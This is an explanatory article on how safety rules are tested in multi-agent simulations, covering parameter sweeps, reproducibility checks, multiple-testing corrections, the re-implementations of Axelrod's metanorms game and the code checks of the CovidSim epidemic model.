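# Red-teaming, parameter sweeps and reproducibility checks in multi-agent simulations of safety rules

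## What has to be tested when a safety rule is tested in simulation

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which many separate decision-makers, called agents, act on one another and produce a collective outcome. Social scientists usually call it an agent-based model. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, trace the method to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s. Researchers have since used it to study subjects such as collective action, political polarisation and financial instability. In most of these models the agents are scripted, meaning a programmer fixed their behaviour in code beforehand. Since 2023 a growing number of simulations have used LLM agents, whose decisions come from a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) given a written prompt.

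Some simulations test governance rules, which a designer imposes on the agents to prevent harm, such as a tax, an audit, a sanction, a freeze or a vote. The rules and the measures for judging whether they work together make up a safety framework. In a simulation, a bad rule can fail without hurting anyone. But the test of the rule is only as good as the simulation, so researchers test the simulation too. Red-teaming is a search for behaviour or conditions that make the safety framework fail. A parameter sweep runs the simulation over a range of settings to see how the outcome changes. In a reproducibility check, someone tries to get the same result, either with the original code and settings (reproduction) or by rebuilding the simulation from its published description (re-implementation).

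### A fishery with a catch limit

Suppose twenty skippers share one stock of fish, which regrows between seasons. Each may land up to ten tonnes a season and faces a 10 per cent chance of an audit. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) divide this kind of simulation into four parts: the environment (here the fish), the agents (the skippers), the infrastructure through which agents deal with one another (such as a radio channel) and the control mechanisms (the catch limit and the audits). In the program, the control mechanisms are a few lines of code that draw a random number to decide whether an inspector comes, compare the skipper's landings with the limit and subtract a fine if they exceed it.

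The skippers also need some way of deciding whether to obey. McDonald (2016) describes the usual economic logic: the expected profit from illegal fishing falls as the chance of detection, the chance of prosecution or the penalty rises. Let the excess catch be worth 1,000 dollars, let 80 per cent of detected offences end in a penalty, and let the penalty be 5,000 dollars. Then

expected gain from overfishing = 1,000 − (0.10 × 0.80 × 5,000) = 600 dollars

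and a skipper who only calculates will overfish. The gain reaches zero at an audit chance of 25 per cent.

Now suppose a team runs the model for fifty seasons with a 30 per cent chance of an audit, then runs it again with no audits. More fish are left in the audited version, so the team reports that random audits make the fishery safer. That claim depends on much besides the audits.

The claim depends on how the skippers behave. *Global Scope and Economics of Illegal Fishing* points to evidence that moral and social considerations, as well as economic ones, affect how much people fish illegally. Skippers who care about their reputation in the harbour won't all switch from cheating to honesty when the audit chance passes 25 per cent, as those who weigh only profit do. The claim depends just as much on the parameters, since in this model it is true at an audit chance of 30 per cent and false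 at 20.

The result also depends on the outcome measure, which here was the number of fish. If the team had instead counted the violations that inspectors found, a good rule could have looked bad. If doubling the audit chance from 10 to 20 per cent cuts the number of cheats from ten to eight, inspectors find an average of 1.6 cheats a season instead of one. Chance affects the result too. In each run, meaning one complete execution of the simulation, random draws determine which skippers meet an inspector and, perhaps, in which years the fish breed well. A number called the seed fixes those draws, so anyone can repeat a run by using the same seed, or get a different history by changing it. With only one run on each side of the comparison, the extra fish may be luck.

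### Four questions

Whether to believe the team comes down to four questions, and a good answer to one can sit beside a bad answer to another:

1. Does the code do what its description says?
2. Does the result repeat?
3. Does it survive other settings and attackers?
4. Does it hold outside the simulation?

Sargent (2012), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, uses the term verification for checking the code against the description. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, repeat a colleague's advice to assume that any simulation contains bugs, however careful its builder. One of their examples is a loop that should cover every agent but covers only some. In the fishery, such a loop could leave five of the twenty skippers free from audits with no visible sign of the error on the screen. Another example is that standard computer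 arithmetic gives a result slightly below zero for 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2. The program may therefore fine a skipper who has 0.6 tonnes of allowance left and lands 0.4 and then 0.2, even though these landings use up the allowance exactly.

A sweep to extreme values exposes some of these mistakes with little effort (with no audits there should be no fines). Re-implementation is a more thorough test because it also checks the description. *Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) separates the conceptual model, usually a text that a computer cannot run, from its implementation in code. "Each skipper faces a 10 per cent chance of an audit" belongs to the conceptual model. One programmer may implement it by drawing a random number for every skipper, while another may send the inspector to exactly two of the twenty each season. Both programs average two audits a season, and a reader of the published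 text could not tell which one produced the results.

A simulation result can be repeated in several ways. Rerunning the original code with the original seed shows that the published numbers came from the published program, but it also repeats every bug. Using new seeds shows whether the reported run was typical. Re-implementing the model changes much more at once. Wilensky and Rand list time, hardware, programming language, toolkit, algorithms and authors as things that may differ. Researchers then grade how closely the results agree, from identical numbers down to effects in the same direction.

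A result can be reproducible and still depend on an assumption nobody thought important. Galán and colleagues call this an artefact rather than an error, because the code does what its author intended but the author is wrong about which assumption produces the result. For example, if the skippers fish in the same order every season, those at the end of the list can't catch enough to break the limit when fish are scarce. The low rate of violations that the team credits to its audits then comes partly from the fixed order. A wide parameter sweep can reveal artefacts only in features that have a setting to vary. To test other features, someone has to write an alternative version of the simulation, in this case one that shuffles the order.

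These tests check for robustness, meaning whether a conclusion survives reasonable changes to settings, wording, model or code. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that validation work has focused almost entirely on whether a simulation resembles the world and has neglected robustness. They would ask fairly little of studies that only explore ideas and the most of claims about policy, because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a prediction. The claim that a rule makes a system safer is a claim about policy, so it would have to meet the strictest standard.

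An adaptive adversary, which changes its behaviour in response to the rules it faces, is a harder test of a safety rule than altered settings are. In the fishery where the inspector makes exactly two visits a season, a skipper who hears of the second visit over the radio can overfish from then on with no risk of being caught. A sweep of the audit chance would not find this as long as every simulated skipper based decisions on the average chance of an audit.

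External validity is whether a result holds outside the simulation, and none of the three practices can establish it. A sweep compares the program with itself at other settings, and a re-implementation compares it with a second program built from the same description. A red team can use only the moves that the code contains, so if the simulated fishery has one harbour and honest inspectors, the team cannot try landing fish elsewhere at night or offering a bribe. These practices can refute a claim, but supporting a claim about real fisheries takes evidence from real fisheries. Even that evidence has limits. Sargent points out that a model valid under one set of conditions may be invalid under another, and that passing under many conditions does not guarantee validity everywhere. A new safety rule is harder to validate because it has never been in force, so there is no record to compare with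 the simulation. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor that grows with doubt about the simulation's realism. A factor of five would turn a 2 per cent failure rate into 10 per cent, but the simulation cannot determine the factor, so investigators have to choose it by judgement.

### Why nobody tests every setting

Testing every combination of settings would address doubts about the ones chosen, but the number of runs grows quickly. A framework with seven rules, each at five possible levels, has 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations, which makes 390,625 runs at five seeds each. If a run takes one second, the sweep takes four and a half days on a single processor; if a run takes a minute, it takes about nine months. Adding an eighth rule with five levels would multiply the number of runs by five.

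One way researchers reduce the number of runs is a one-at-a-time sweep, which changes one setting while all others stay at their default. For the seven rules, this means 29 settings and, at five seeds, 145 runs. But such a sweep can miss interactions between settings. In the fishery, the expected penalty for overfishing at the default settings is 400 dollars, against a gain of 1,000. Doubling either the audit chance or the fine raises the expected penalty to 800 dollars, and everyone still cheats. Doubling both raises it to 1,600 dollars, and everyone obeys. A one-at-a-time sweep over those values would show no effect from either setting. Global sensitivity analysis addresses this by varying all chosen settings together, usually over a sample of combinations, and dividing the variation in outcome among the settings and their interactions.

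Sampling can still miss a rare failure. If the stock collapses in one run out of 1,000, a team that makes 300 runs has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no collapse. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial tests over long repetition under normal conditions when the concern is rare failures. A search that targets failures needs fewer runs to find one, but it doesn't estimate how often they would occur under normal conditions.

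### Telling an effect from luck

Say the team now makes thirty runs with audits and thirty without. The audited fisheries end with 460 tonnes of fish on average and the others with 400, and within each group the results scatter with a standard deviation of 120 tonnes. How far would the 60-tonne difference typically stray if the team repeated the whole experiment with new seeds? The standard error gives the answer:

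120 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 31 tonnes

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, here from −2 to 122 tonnes. Intervals built this way contain the true difference in 95 out of 100 repeated experiments. Since this one includes zero, the team cannot rule out that the audits have no effect. With 120 runs on each side, the standard error would halve, and the interval around the same difference would be roughly 30 to 90 tonnes. But the "true difference" is a property of the program, so more runs would help the team estimate the simulated effect more precisely, but not what audits would do at sea.

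Thirty runs of twenty skippers over fifty seasons supply 30,000 observations, but these are not independent, because skippers in the same run share the same fish and the same bad years. Ye and colleagues treat each run as a single observation and do thirty runs per condition. Tests of language models raise a similar problem. *evalci (2026)*, which introduces a software library for comparing such tests, cites work in which standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same item were more than three times as large as the naive ones.

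Testing many rules also makes it more likely that a useless one will appear to work. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the rule had no effect, and researchers often accept anything below 0.05. If they test four useless audit schemes independently at that threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. With twenty schemes, it is 64 per cent.

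The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Suppose four schemes give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040. Only the scheme at 0.004 passes the corrected threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Holm's method tests the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold at each step. Here, 0.004 passes against 0.05/4, 0.015 passes against 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167, and 0.030 fails against 0.05/2 = 0.025. The procedure stops at the first failure, so the scheme at 0.040 also fails, although it would have passed if tested alone. Both methods hold the chance of any false success to 5 per cent. Holm's method never accepts fewer schemes than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except that it is easier to calculate.

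### Agents that run on language models

With scripted skippers, a sceptic can read the program to see why they cheat. An LLM agent's decision depends on its prompt and on the model's weights, which *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap (2025)* describes as opaque and uninspectable. The prompt is therefore a parameter too, but an awkward one, because an instruction such as "you are a prudent skipper" can't be varied along a scale. Reid and colleagues hold that changing the wording effectively means testing a different agent. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to the design, such as who can talk to whom, from changes to its presentation, such as the order of the instructions. Scripted agents have no counterpart to the second kind.

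Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, warn that language models tend to act like an average person. In their review of 21 studies, fewer than half explicitly assessed how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those found less variation than among people. Twenty near-identical simulated skippers may all obey a rule or all cheat, whereas in a real harbour some would obey and others would cheat. Repeated runs could then agree closely and give a narrow confidence interval around an unrealistic result.

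This matters less when the agents are not standing in for people. Reid and colleagues consider organisations that plan to deploy LLM agents. In that case, the simulation can use the same agents that will be deployed, with the same prompts and tools, so that only their surroundings are simulated.

Cost makes all the checks harder. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation, in which 100 agents each have ten interactions in each of 100 steps, needs 100,000 calls to the model. That comes to $5 a run at the cheapest OpenAI rate of June 2025. Testing two parameters at ten values each, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With a more capable model at $100 a run, the same sweep costs $100,000 (the paper gives half a million by mistake). At $5 a run, the full grid for seven rules would cost nearly $2 million. Larger populations are even more expensive. One 15-step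 run with 19,235 agents in *SocioVerse2 (2026)*, a framework for simulating societies over time, took about 275,000 calls even after its builders had grouped similar agents together. Cost may help explain why most of the 35 studies Larooij and Törnberg reviewed rely on a single run.

Setting a random seed does not guarantee that a run can be repeated, because a model on a company's server may answer the same prompt differently each time. The company may also update the model or withdraw it. Critical reviews cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem (2026)* found that results are sensitive to the model's version, so an update may change the outcome even if the researchers' code stays the same. If the company withdraws the model, other teams can still read the code, prompts and logs, but they can only rerun the study with a different model. If the audits fail to protect the fish in the rerun, nobody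 can find out whether the original result was a mistake or a peculiarity of the withdrawn model.

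## Axelrod's norms game and what its re-implementation found

In the fishery, an inspector enforces the catch limit. Many groups have no inspector, and their rules hold only if members punish one another, which usually leaves the punisher worse off. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He defined a norm as existing to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting differently. The model is small enough that other researchers have rebuilt it several times from the published text. Their results largely matched Axelrod's when they ran the model as briefly as he did, but differed when they ran it for longer.

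### The norms game

The game has twenty agents. Each has a boldness and a vengefulness, both set to one of eight values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7. In every round each agent gets one opportunity to defect, meaning to break the norm for its own gain. The program draws a chance of being seen, S, between 0 and 1, and the agent defects if its boldness is greater than S. Each of the other nineteen agents then sees the defection with probability S, and an agent that sees it punishes the defector with a probability equal to its vengefulness.

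| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| An agent defects | +3 for the defector, −1 for each of the other 19 |
| An agent punishes a defector | −9 for the defector, −2 for the punisher |
| An agent punishes a non-punisher (metanorms game only) | −9 for the non-punisher, −2 for the punisher |

Take an agent with a boldness of 3/7 (about 0.43) that faces a 0.3 chance of being seen. It defects, and on average 5.7 of the others see it. If they all have a vengefulness of 2/7, about 1.6 of them punish, and the defector can expect

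3 − (19 × 0.3 × 2/7 × 9) ≈ −11.7 points

If nobody were vengeful, the same defection would earn 3 points while everyone else lost 1.

The program replaces the population after each generation of four rounds. An agent whose score is at least one standard deviation above the average leaves two copies of its strategy. An agent at least one standard deviation below leaves none, and the rest leave one each. The program stores a strategy as six bits, and each bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping when it is copied, so twenty agents produce about 1.2 mutations a generation. Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, read the evolution as a metaphor for how behaviours multiply when people copy what succeeds around them.

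Punishing puts an agent at a disadvantage in this game. Suppose nineteen agents always defect and never punish, while the twentieth punishes every defection it sees. It sees half of them on average, so it punishes 9.5 times a round and loses 19 points. Each defector loses only 4.5 points from being punished, so selection removes the punisher.

Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each. *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2010) reports that two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, meaning the norm had collapsed. Two ended with little of either. Only one ended with the high vengefulness and very low boldness that a working norm requires. Axelrod concluded from these mixed results that the norm would collapse in the long term.

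### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. In the metanorms game, an agent that sees a defection and lets it pass risks punishment itself. Each of the other eighteen agents (everyone except the defector and the agent that let it pass) notices the lapse with the same probability S and punishes it according to the same vengefulness.

In the example above, an agent that ignores the defection can expect to lose 18 × 0.3 × 2/7 × 9 ≈ 13.9 points, whereas an agent that punishes the defector loses 2, so punishing is now the better choice. Axelrod again made five runs of 100 generations, and all five ended with the norm in place. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

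### A thousand runs of a million generations

Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games from Axelrod's description. They kept his parameter values but ran each game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, or up to two million times as many generations in total as he had run. They do not fault him for running fewer, since nobody had the computing power in 1986.

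The re-implementation supported Axelrod's conclusion that the norm almost always collapses in the first game, which has no metanorms. The longer runs also explain why his five runs gave different results, because after only 100 generations the population may still be in any of several states.

Axelrod's conclusion about the metanorms game did not hold. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as he had found. But as the runs continued, it broke down in more and more of them, and Mahmoud and colleagues reported that nearly 70 per cent ended in collapse.

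More runs of the same length would not have revealed the problem to Axelrod. If he had made 1,000 runs of 100 generations, nearly all would have given the same result, and he would have had a narrow confidence interval around a result that does not hold over more generations. Run length was a hidden parameter, easy to leave out of a sweep because it looks like a matter of computing budget rather than a feature of the simulated society. Even Galán and Izquierdo's nine-entry table of Axelrod's parameter values omits the number of generations.

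### Why the norm fails late

Selection rewards agents for doing better than the others, so what counts is the gap between scores. Suppose everyone is fully vengeful. A defection earns the defector 3 points and costs each rival 1, which puts the defector 4 ahead. Against this, it can expect to lose 19 × 9 × S = 171S points to punishers, while each rival spends 2S on punishing. The two sides balance when

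4 = 171S − 2S, so S = 4/169 ≈ 0.024

Agents therefore evolve towards defecting only when the chance of being seen is below about 2.4 per cent. Galán and Izquierdo show that this is one of two stable states in a simplified version of the game where boldness can take any value. The other is collapse of the norm, with full boldness and no vengefulness.

But the metanorm works only when defections are visible. At a 1 per cent chance of being seen, an agent that ignores a defection loses an average of 18 × 0.01 × 9 ≈ 1.6 points, even if everyone else is fully vengeful. Punishing the defection would lose it 2 points, so ignoring it is the better choice. As forgiving agents spread, ignoring defections becomes safe at higher levels of boldness too, which reinforces the decline.

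Often no agent defects. Every agent then has the same score, so selection has no effect and vengefulness drifts at random. Usually a defection occurs before vengefulness has drifted too low, and selection raises it again. Very occasionally, vengefulness is already so low that a bold mutant goes unpunished and its descendants take over.

Recovering from collapse is harder. A lone enforcer among nineteen agents that always defect and never punish now has to punish them both for defecting and for ignoring each other's defections. With Axelrod's payoffs, the enforcer loses 247 points a round on average, while each of the others loses 58.5 from its punishments. Populations sometimes recover at his mutation rate, but they spend most of their time collapsed. Mahmoud and colleagues read the earlier results as showing that the drift towards collapse takes about 300,000 generations, so Axelrod's runs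 covered about a three-thousandth of it.

The proviso about favourable starting conditions fails too. Each of the 20 agents has 64 possible strategies, so the population has 64²⁰ (about 10³⁶) possible states, and mutation can take it from any state to any other in one step. By a standard theorem about such processes, the long-run share of time the population spends in each state does not depend on where it began. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a short mathematical note on the game, adds that this is no longer true without mutation, since a population of identical agents could then never change. When Mahmoud and colleagues switched mutation off, the starting mix decided the outcome within the first generation. Some of those populations stayed bold and vengeful, with agents defecting despite the punishments.

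What happens after 300,000 generations may not matter for human groups. If a generation stands for a week, that is nearly 5,800 years, and no society keeps the same rules for so long. Galán and Izquierdo reply to this objection that the model does not say how long a generation lasts. They add that short runs can only show whether metanorms delay a collapse, which is fairly obvious without a simulation. Long runs may also matter more in other applications. *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) is aimed at file-sharing and sensor networks, where 300,000 generations would take about three and a half days if each lasted one second. For human groups, the objection seems fair. Someone who needs a norm to last 100 generations could still rely on Axelrod's result, provided it did not depend too much on his other settings.

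### Changing the mutation rate, the payoffs and the selection rule

Galán and Izquierdo varied three other features, running each variation 1,000 times for up to 200,000 generations. When they cut the mutation rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the norm collapsed much sooner and stayed collapsed for longer. At the lower rate, a mutation occurs only about once every eight generations, so vengefulness has more time to drift before a new defector appears and selection corrects the drift.

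Galán and Izquierdo also considered the payoffs extreme. In one round an agent can gain 3 points from defecting, lose up to 171 for it, and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. People may complain about someone who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom criticize colleagues who don't complain. So Galán and Izquierdo next divided both metanorm payoffs by ten, to −0.9 for the non-punisher and −0.2 for the punisher. The norm collapsed quickly and did not recover.

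Mahmoud and colleagues think this result was obvious, and the arithmetic supports them. Among fully vengeful agents, one that looks away now loses 18 × 0.9 × S = 16.2S points on average, where S is the chance of being seen. Punishing loses it 2 points, so looking away is better unless S is above 12 per cent. The experiment shows that Axelrod's result needs heavy penalties for looking away, but not how heavy, since Galán and Izquierdo tried only one reduced pair of values.

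Surprisingly, raising the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10 made the norm hold in almost all runs. The balance point moves from 4/169 to 11/169, so agents defect even when their chance of being seen is as high as 6.5 per cent. Others then more often catch agents who see a defection and don't punish it, which keeps vengefulness high. A milder punishment for defectors works in much the same way, so a designer who tried to strengthen the norm by making defection less attractive would have weakened it.

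The selection rule is a different kind of setting, because it has no scale to vary. Axelrod's idea was that successful strategies spread, and his rule about standard deviations is one way among many to program that. Galán and Izquierdo wrote three alternatives:

- random tournament, which draws two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score, twenty times over
- roulette wheel, which copies agents with a probability proportional to their lead over the lowest scorer
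- average selection, which copies everyone at or above the average twice and drops the rest

Changing the selection rule changed the results a good deal in both the short and long term. Under random tournament, the norm collapsed quickly, and the long-run probability of finding it collapsed was close to one. All three alternatives make copying more random than Axelrod's rule does, so vengefulness can drift further in a single generation. The short-term differences also count against the short-term reading of his result, since the idea of a metanorm gives no reason to prefer his selection rule to the others.

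### What to do when everyone ties

The re-implementation also had to handle a case that Axelrod's text leaves open. When nobody defects, all scores are zero and so is the standard deviation, so every agent is both at least one standard deviation above the average and at least one below it. Galán and Izquierdo copied every agent twice and then deleted half of the copies at random. They warned in a note that another choice could change the long-term results significantly.

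In a tie, Mahmoud and colleagues' program instead copies each agent once, so only mutations change the next generation. Of their 1,000 runs of a million generations each, 128 (13 per cent) ended in collapse.

In one example from the re-implementation, a population with no boldness had eleven agents at full vengefulness, four at 0.8 and five at zero. After one generation of doubling and random deletion, those counts were seven, five and eight. Average vengefulness fell from 0.71 to 0.55 although no agent had done anything, because of how the program handles ties.

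The gap between 70 and 13 per cent is too large to be due to chance, because with 1,000 runs on each side the margins of error are about three points or less. But some of it could come from other differences between the two programs. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report a collapse rate for their own code under the doubling rule, which would have isolated the effect.

They also tested different mutation rates. At 0.1 per cent, 20 of 50 runs collapsed within 400,000 generations, which fits the earlier finding. At 0.01 per cent, none did. In a finer sweep, with ten runs of a million generations at each rate, collapse peaked at 80 per cent of runs around a mutation rate of 0.5 per cent and was less common at lower and higher rates. Depending on the rates chosen, someone who tested only two could have concluded either that mutation protects the norm or that it destroys it.

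Ten runs per mutation rate give only a rough estimate of how often the norm collapses. Eight collapses in ten runs are compatible with a true collapse rate of about 44 to 97 per cent. The norm may also survive at the lowest mutation rate only because the runs stopped too early. Under this tie rule, a population without defectors changes only through mutation, which happens about once in 83 generations at the lowest rate. That amounts to about 4,800 mutations in 400,000 generations, compared with 480,000 at Axelrod's rate.

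### Who punishes and who can see

In Axelrod's model, a single vengefulness trait determines how readily agents punish both defectors and those who let defections go unpunished. He thought this link was essential. Without it, agents might stop punishing those who tolerate defection, and then stop punishing defectors because they would no longer be punished for failing to do so. Galán and Izquierdo also expected the norm to fail without the link, but did not test this. Prietula and Conway tested it by letting the two kinds of vengefulness evolve separately. The norm still emerged, and enforcement became more efficient. Because they found that five runs of 100 generations were too few for stable results, they used longer runs and made 100 per condition. Their replication generally supported Axelrod.

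Another assumption is that every agent can observe every other. In *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, Galán, Łatek and Rizi (2011) placed 50 agents on about 6,000 networks, where agents could punish only those they were linked to, and ran the game for 50,000 generations. They counted a norm as established when average boldness was at most 1/7 and average vengefulness at least 6/7, and as collapsed when boldness was at least 6/7 and vengefulness at most 1/7. The norm was collapsed 95 per cent of the time on one of their example networks and established 95 per cent of the time on another.

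Much of the difference came from how many closed trios the network contained, meaning groups of three agents all linked to one another. A metanorm needs these trios because the third agent has to see both the defection and the failure to punish it. For a given number of trios, extra links made the norm less likely to hold. In a 2015 paper, Mahmoud and colleagues object to another assumption in Axelrod's game, that agents can copy the strategies of successful agents, because those strategies would be private in a real network.

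### Three grades of agreement

Whether these re-implementations reproduced Axelrod's result depends on how close a match one asks for. Axelrod himself helped to work out the terms. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, tried to reproduce his model of how culture spreads inside Sugarscape, a larger simulation that two of them had built for other purposes. They distinguish three grades:

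1. Numerical identity: both models give the same numbers.
2. Distributional equivalence: statistical tests cannot tell the two sets of results apart.
3. Relational equivalence: both models show the same pattern, for example that some quantity falls as the population grows.

Their own attempt reached the second grade in eleven of twelve comparisons. In the twelfth, with 400 agents, Axelrod's model ended with an average of 16.25 distinct cultural regions and Sugarscape with 9.23. Both figures were lower than with 100 agents, so the two models still showed the same pattern. The authors traced the mismatch to the order in which agents took turns, a difference they had noticed earlier but thought too small to remove. The mismatch disappeared when they removed that difference.

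The metanorms game runs on random draws, so a re-implementation could not realistically match Axelrod's numbers exactly. At 100 generations, the results do not distinguish Axelrod's program from Galán and Izquierdo's, since the norm held in all five of his runs and in almost all of their 1,000. But five runs are too few to rule out a large difference. A faulty copy in which the norm held only 60 per cent of the time would still produce five successes out of five in 8 per cent of attempts, too often to reject it at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Axtell and colleagues warn that the smaller the sample, the easier it is to "show" that two models are equivalent. At a million generations the samples are large, and the two later programs clearly fail the distributional test against each other.

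Axelrod's finding replicates best at the relational grade. In both later programs, collapse was less common with metanorms than without them. In Galán and Izquierdo's program, the norm collapsed in nearly 70 per cent of runs with metanorms and almost always without them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' program, it collapsed in 13 per cent of runs with metanorms and in ten runs out of ten without them. The claim that metanorms help therefore held under a change of program, a change of tie rule and a ten-thousandfold increase in run length, but the stronger claim that they prevent defection did not. Even the weaker claim depends on Axelrod's selection rule, because under random tournament the metanorms game collapses almost every time, so metanorms can make very little difference there.

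## CovidSim: repeating the code and measuring its uncertainty

Axelrod's game fits on a page, so other researchers could rebuild it from his description. CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London, has 940 input parameters, and the people who checked it in 2020 reran the program instead. Their check also mattered more, because Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial had used an earlier version for *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March. The team predicted about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain if nobody acted to stop the epidemic, and the UK went into lockdown a little over a week later.

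### Closures that switch on and off

CovidSim is an individual-based model, the epidemiologists' term for a multi-agent simulation whose agents are people. It places tens of millions of simulated people on a map of the country according to census data, groups them into households and assigns them to schools, universities and workplaces. The agents are scripted and make no decisions. When an infected person meets an uninfected one, a random draw determines whether the virus spreads.

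The speed of the epidemic depends largely on the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune and no controls are in force. Controls or immunity reduce this number to a lower value, R, and the epidemic shrinks once R is below 1. Ferguson and colleagues assumed an R0 of 2.4 and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.

The governance rules in the simulation were public health measures: isolating people with symptoms at home, quarantining their households, distancing for the over-70s, distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities. Each measure changes how often people meet. Household quarantine, for example, cuts contacts in the community by 75 per cent for 14 days and doubles contacts within the home. The team assumed that half of households would comply.

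Because nobody could keep everything closed until a vaccine arrived, the team also simulated turning closures and general distancing on and off. These measures start when the number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care in a week exceeds an "on" threshold, and stop when it falls below an "off" threshold. Isolation and quarantine continue throughout. The table gives the predicted deaths over two years when all four measures are used and the "off" threshold is a quarter of the "on" threshold.

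| R0 | No measures | "On" at 60 patients a week | "On" at 400 patients a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 5,600 | 26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 6,900 | 31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 8,700 | 39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 |

Acting early seems to add little time under distancing here. At an R0 of 2.4, distancing was in force 78 per cent of the time with the lower threshold and 71 per cent with the higher one, but the higher threshold led to more than four times as many deaths.

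The full sweep covered 60 settings, combining four values of R0, five "on" thresholds and three packages of measures. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that a lower "off" threshold saves lives, but for one package, deaths rose from 12,000 to 15,000 and then fell to 14,000 as they raised the threshold, and that fall may be due to chance.

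### The same seed with different results

Imperial released a cleaned-up version of the code in April 2020, but not the original. On 6 May a programmer using the pseudonym Sue Denim published a hostile review, *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (Denim, 2020). Daily Friend (2020), a South African site also critical of the code, highlighted the review's claim that the program could give different output when run twice with the same seed and inputs. David Richards, co-founder of a software company, told the *Daily Telegraph* that the model was a "buggy mess", Medical Brief reported.

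Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, reviewed the complaints about CovidSim in a post on the Communications of the ACM blog. Many were about the code's style, for example that it lacked comments and that the original was a single file of 15,000 lines. He thought the complaint about random seeds was more fundamental, because a program that doesn't repeat its own results seems to fail a basic requirement of science.

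The trouble arose because CovidSim saves time by dividing its work among several threads, which are parts of a program that run at once on different processor cores. The seed fixes the random numbers but not the order in which threads finish, which can depend on whatever else the computer is doing. If two threads are both filling a school with one place left, the faster thread's child gets the place. Another run with the same seed may give the place to the other child, and from then on the two simulated epidemics differ. Programmers at Imperial College London later rewrote the step that assigns people to schools and workplaces so that timing no longer affects it. According to the developers' notes, *CovidSim* now produces identical output as long as the user keeps the seeds and the number of threads the same.

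Unpredictable threads only add another source of randomness to the simulation, and its users should average over many random histories anyway. But the critics had a point about verification. When a programmer edits a deterministic program and the output changes, they know the edit caused it. Without determinism, the change might be chance, so they can mistake a real bug for random variation. Averaging over more runs won't remove a bug that pushes every run the same way.

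Runs that simulate different policies can also differ by chance, even with the same seed. Many epidemic simulations take all their random numbers from one stream. Closing a school removes some contacts, and therefore some draws, so the run with the closure uses every later number for a different purpose than the run without it.

### What the code check established

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, led an independent check for CODECHECK, a scheme in which a reviewer reruns a paper's code and certifies the outcome. CODECHECK (2020) published the certificate on 29 May. Eglen ran the released code and summarised the output with Ferguson's scripts. According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, his summary files were identical to those Ferguson had produced from the same code.

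The results matched the published report less closely, with differences "mostly under 5%". Eglen gave three reasons: the code had become deterministic, the population files were slightly different, and the new figures were averages of ten runs, whereas the March figures came from a single run. One would expect a gap of about this size from chance alone. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran the released code at Edinburgh and found that changing the seeds moved total deaths by around 5% and the epidemic's peak by about five days.

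A separate team, whose study of CovidSim's uncertainty comes later in this section, had access to the original code. It reproduced the March figures exactly, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The same code gave different results on a Linux machine, and the team did not investigate why because Imperial no longer supported that version of the code.

The published numbers therefore came from the program, and the released version gives nearly the same ones, but this doesn't show that the numbers are right. The University of Cambridge noted that Eglen did not review the epidemiology. If Imperial had entered a fatality rate ten times too high, a perfect code check would have reproduced a death toll ten times too high. A program whose results are never exactly the same twice can still support a sound conclusion if the effect is large compared with the scatter. A scatter of five per cent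 on 510,000 deaths is about 25,000, while the strictest policies in the table prevent around half a million.

The prediction of 510,000 deaths hardly needed a simulation. Ferguson and colleagues expected 81 per cent of people to catch the virus without controls and 0.9 per cent of those infected to die, which means roughly 470,000 to 510,000 deaths in a population of 65 to 70 million. A bug in how the program assigns children to schools could barely change this result, which depends on the fatality rate and how far the virus spreads. The prediction of 8,700 deaths under the thermostat policy is much more fragile because it depends on timing, compliance and how several measures interact.

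### When school closures cost lives

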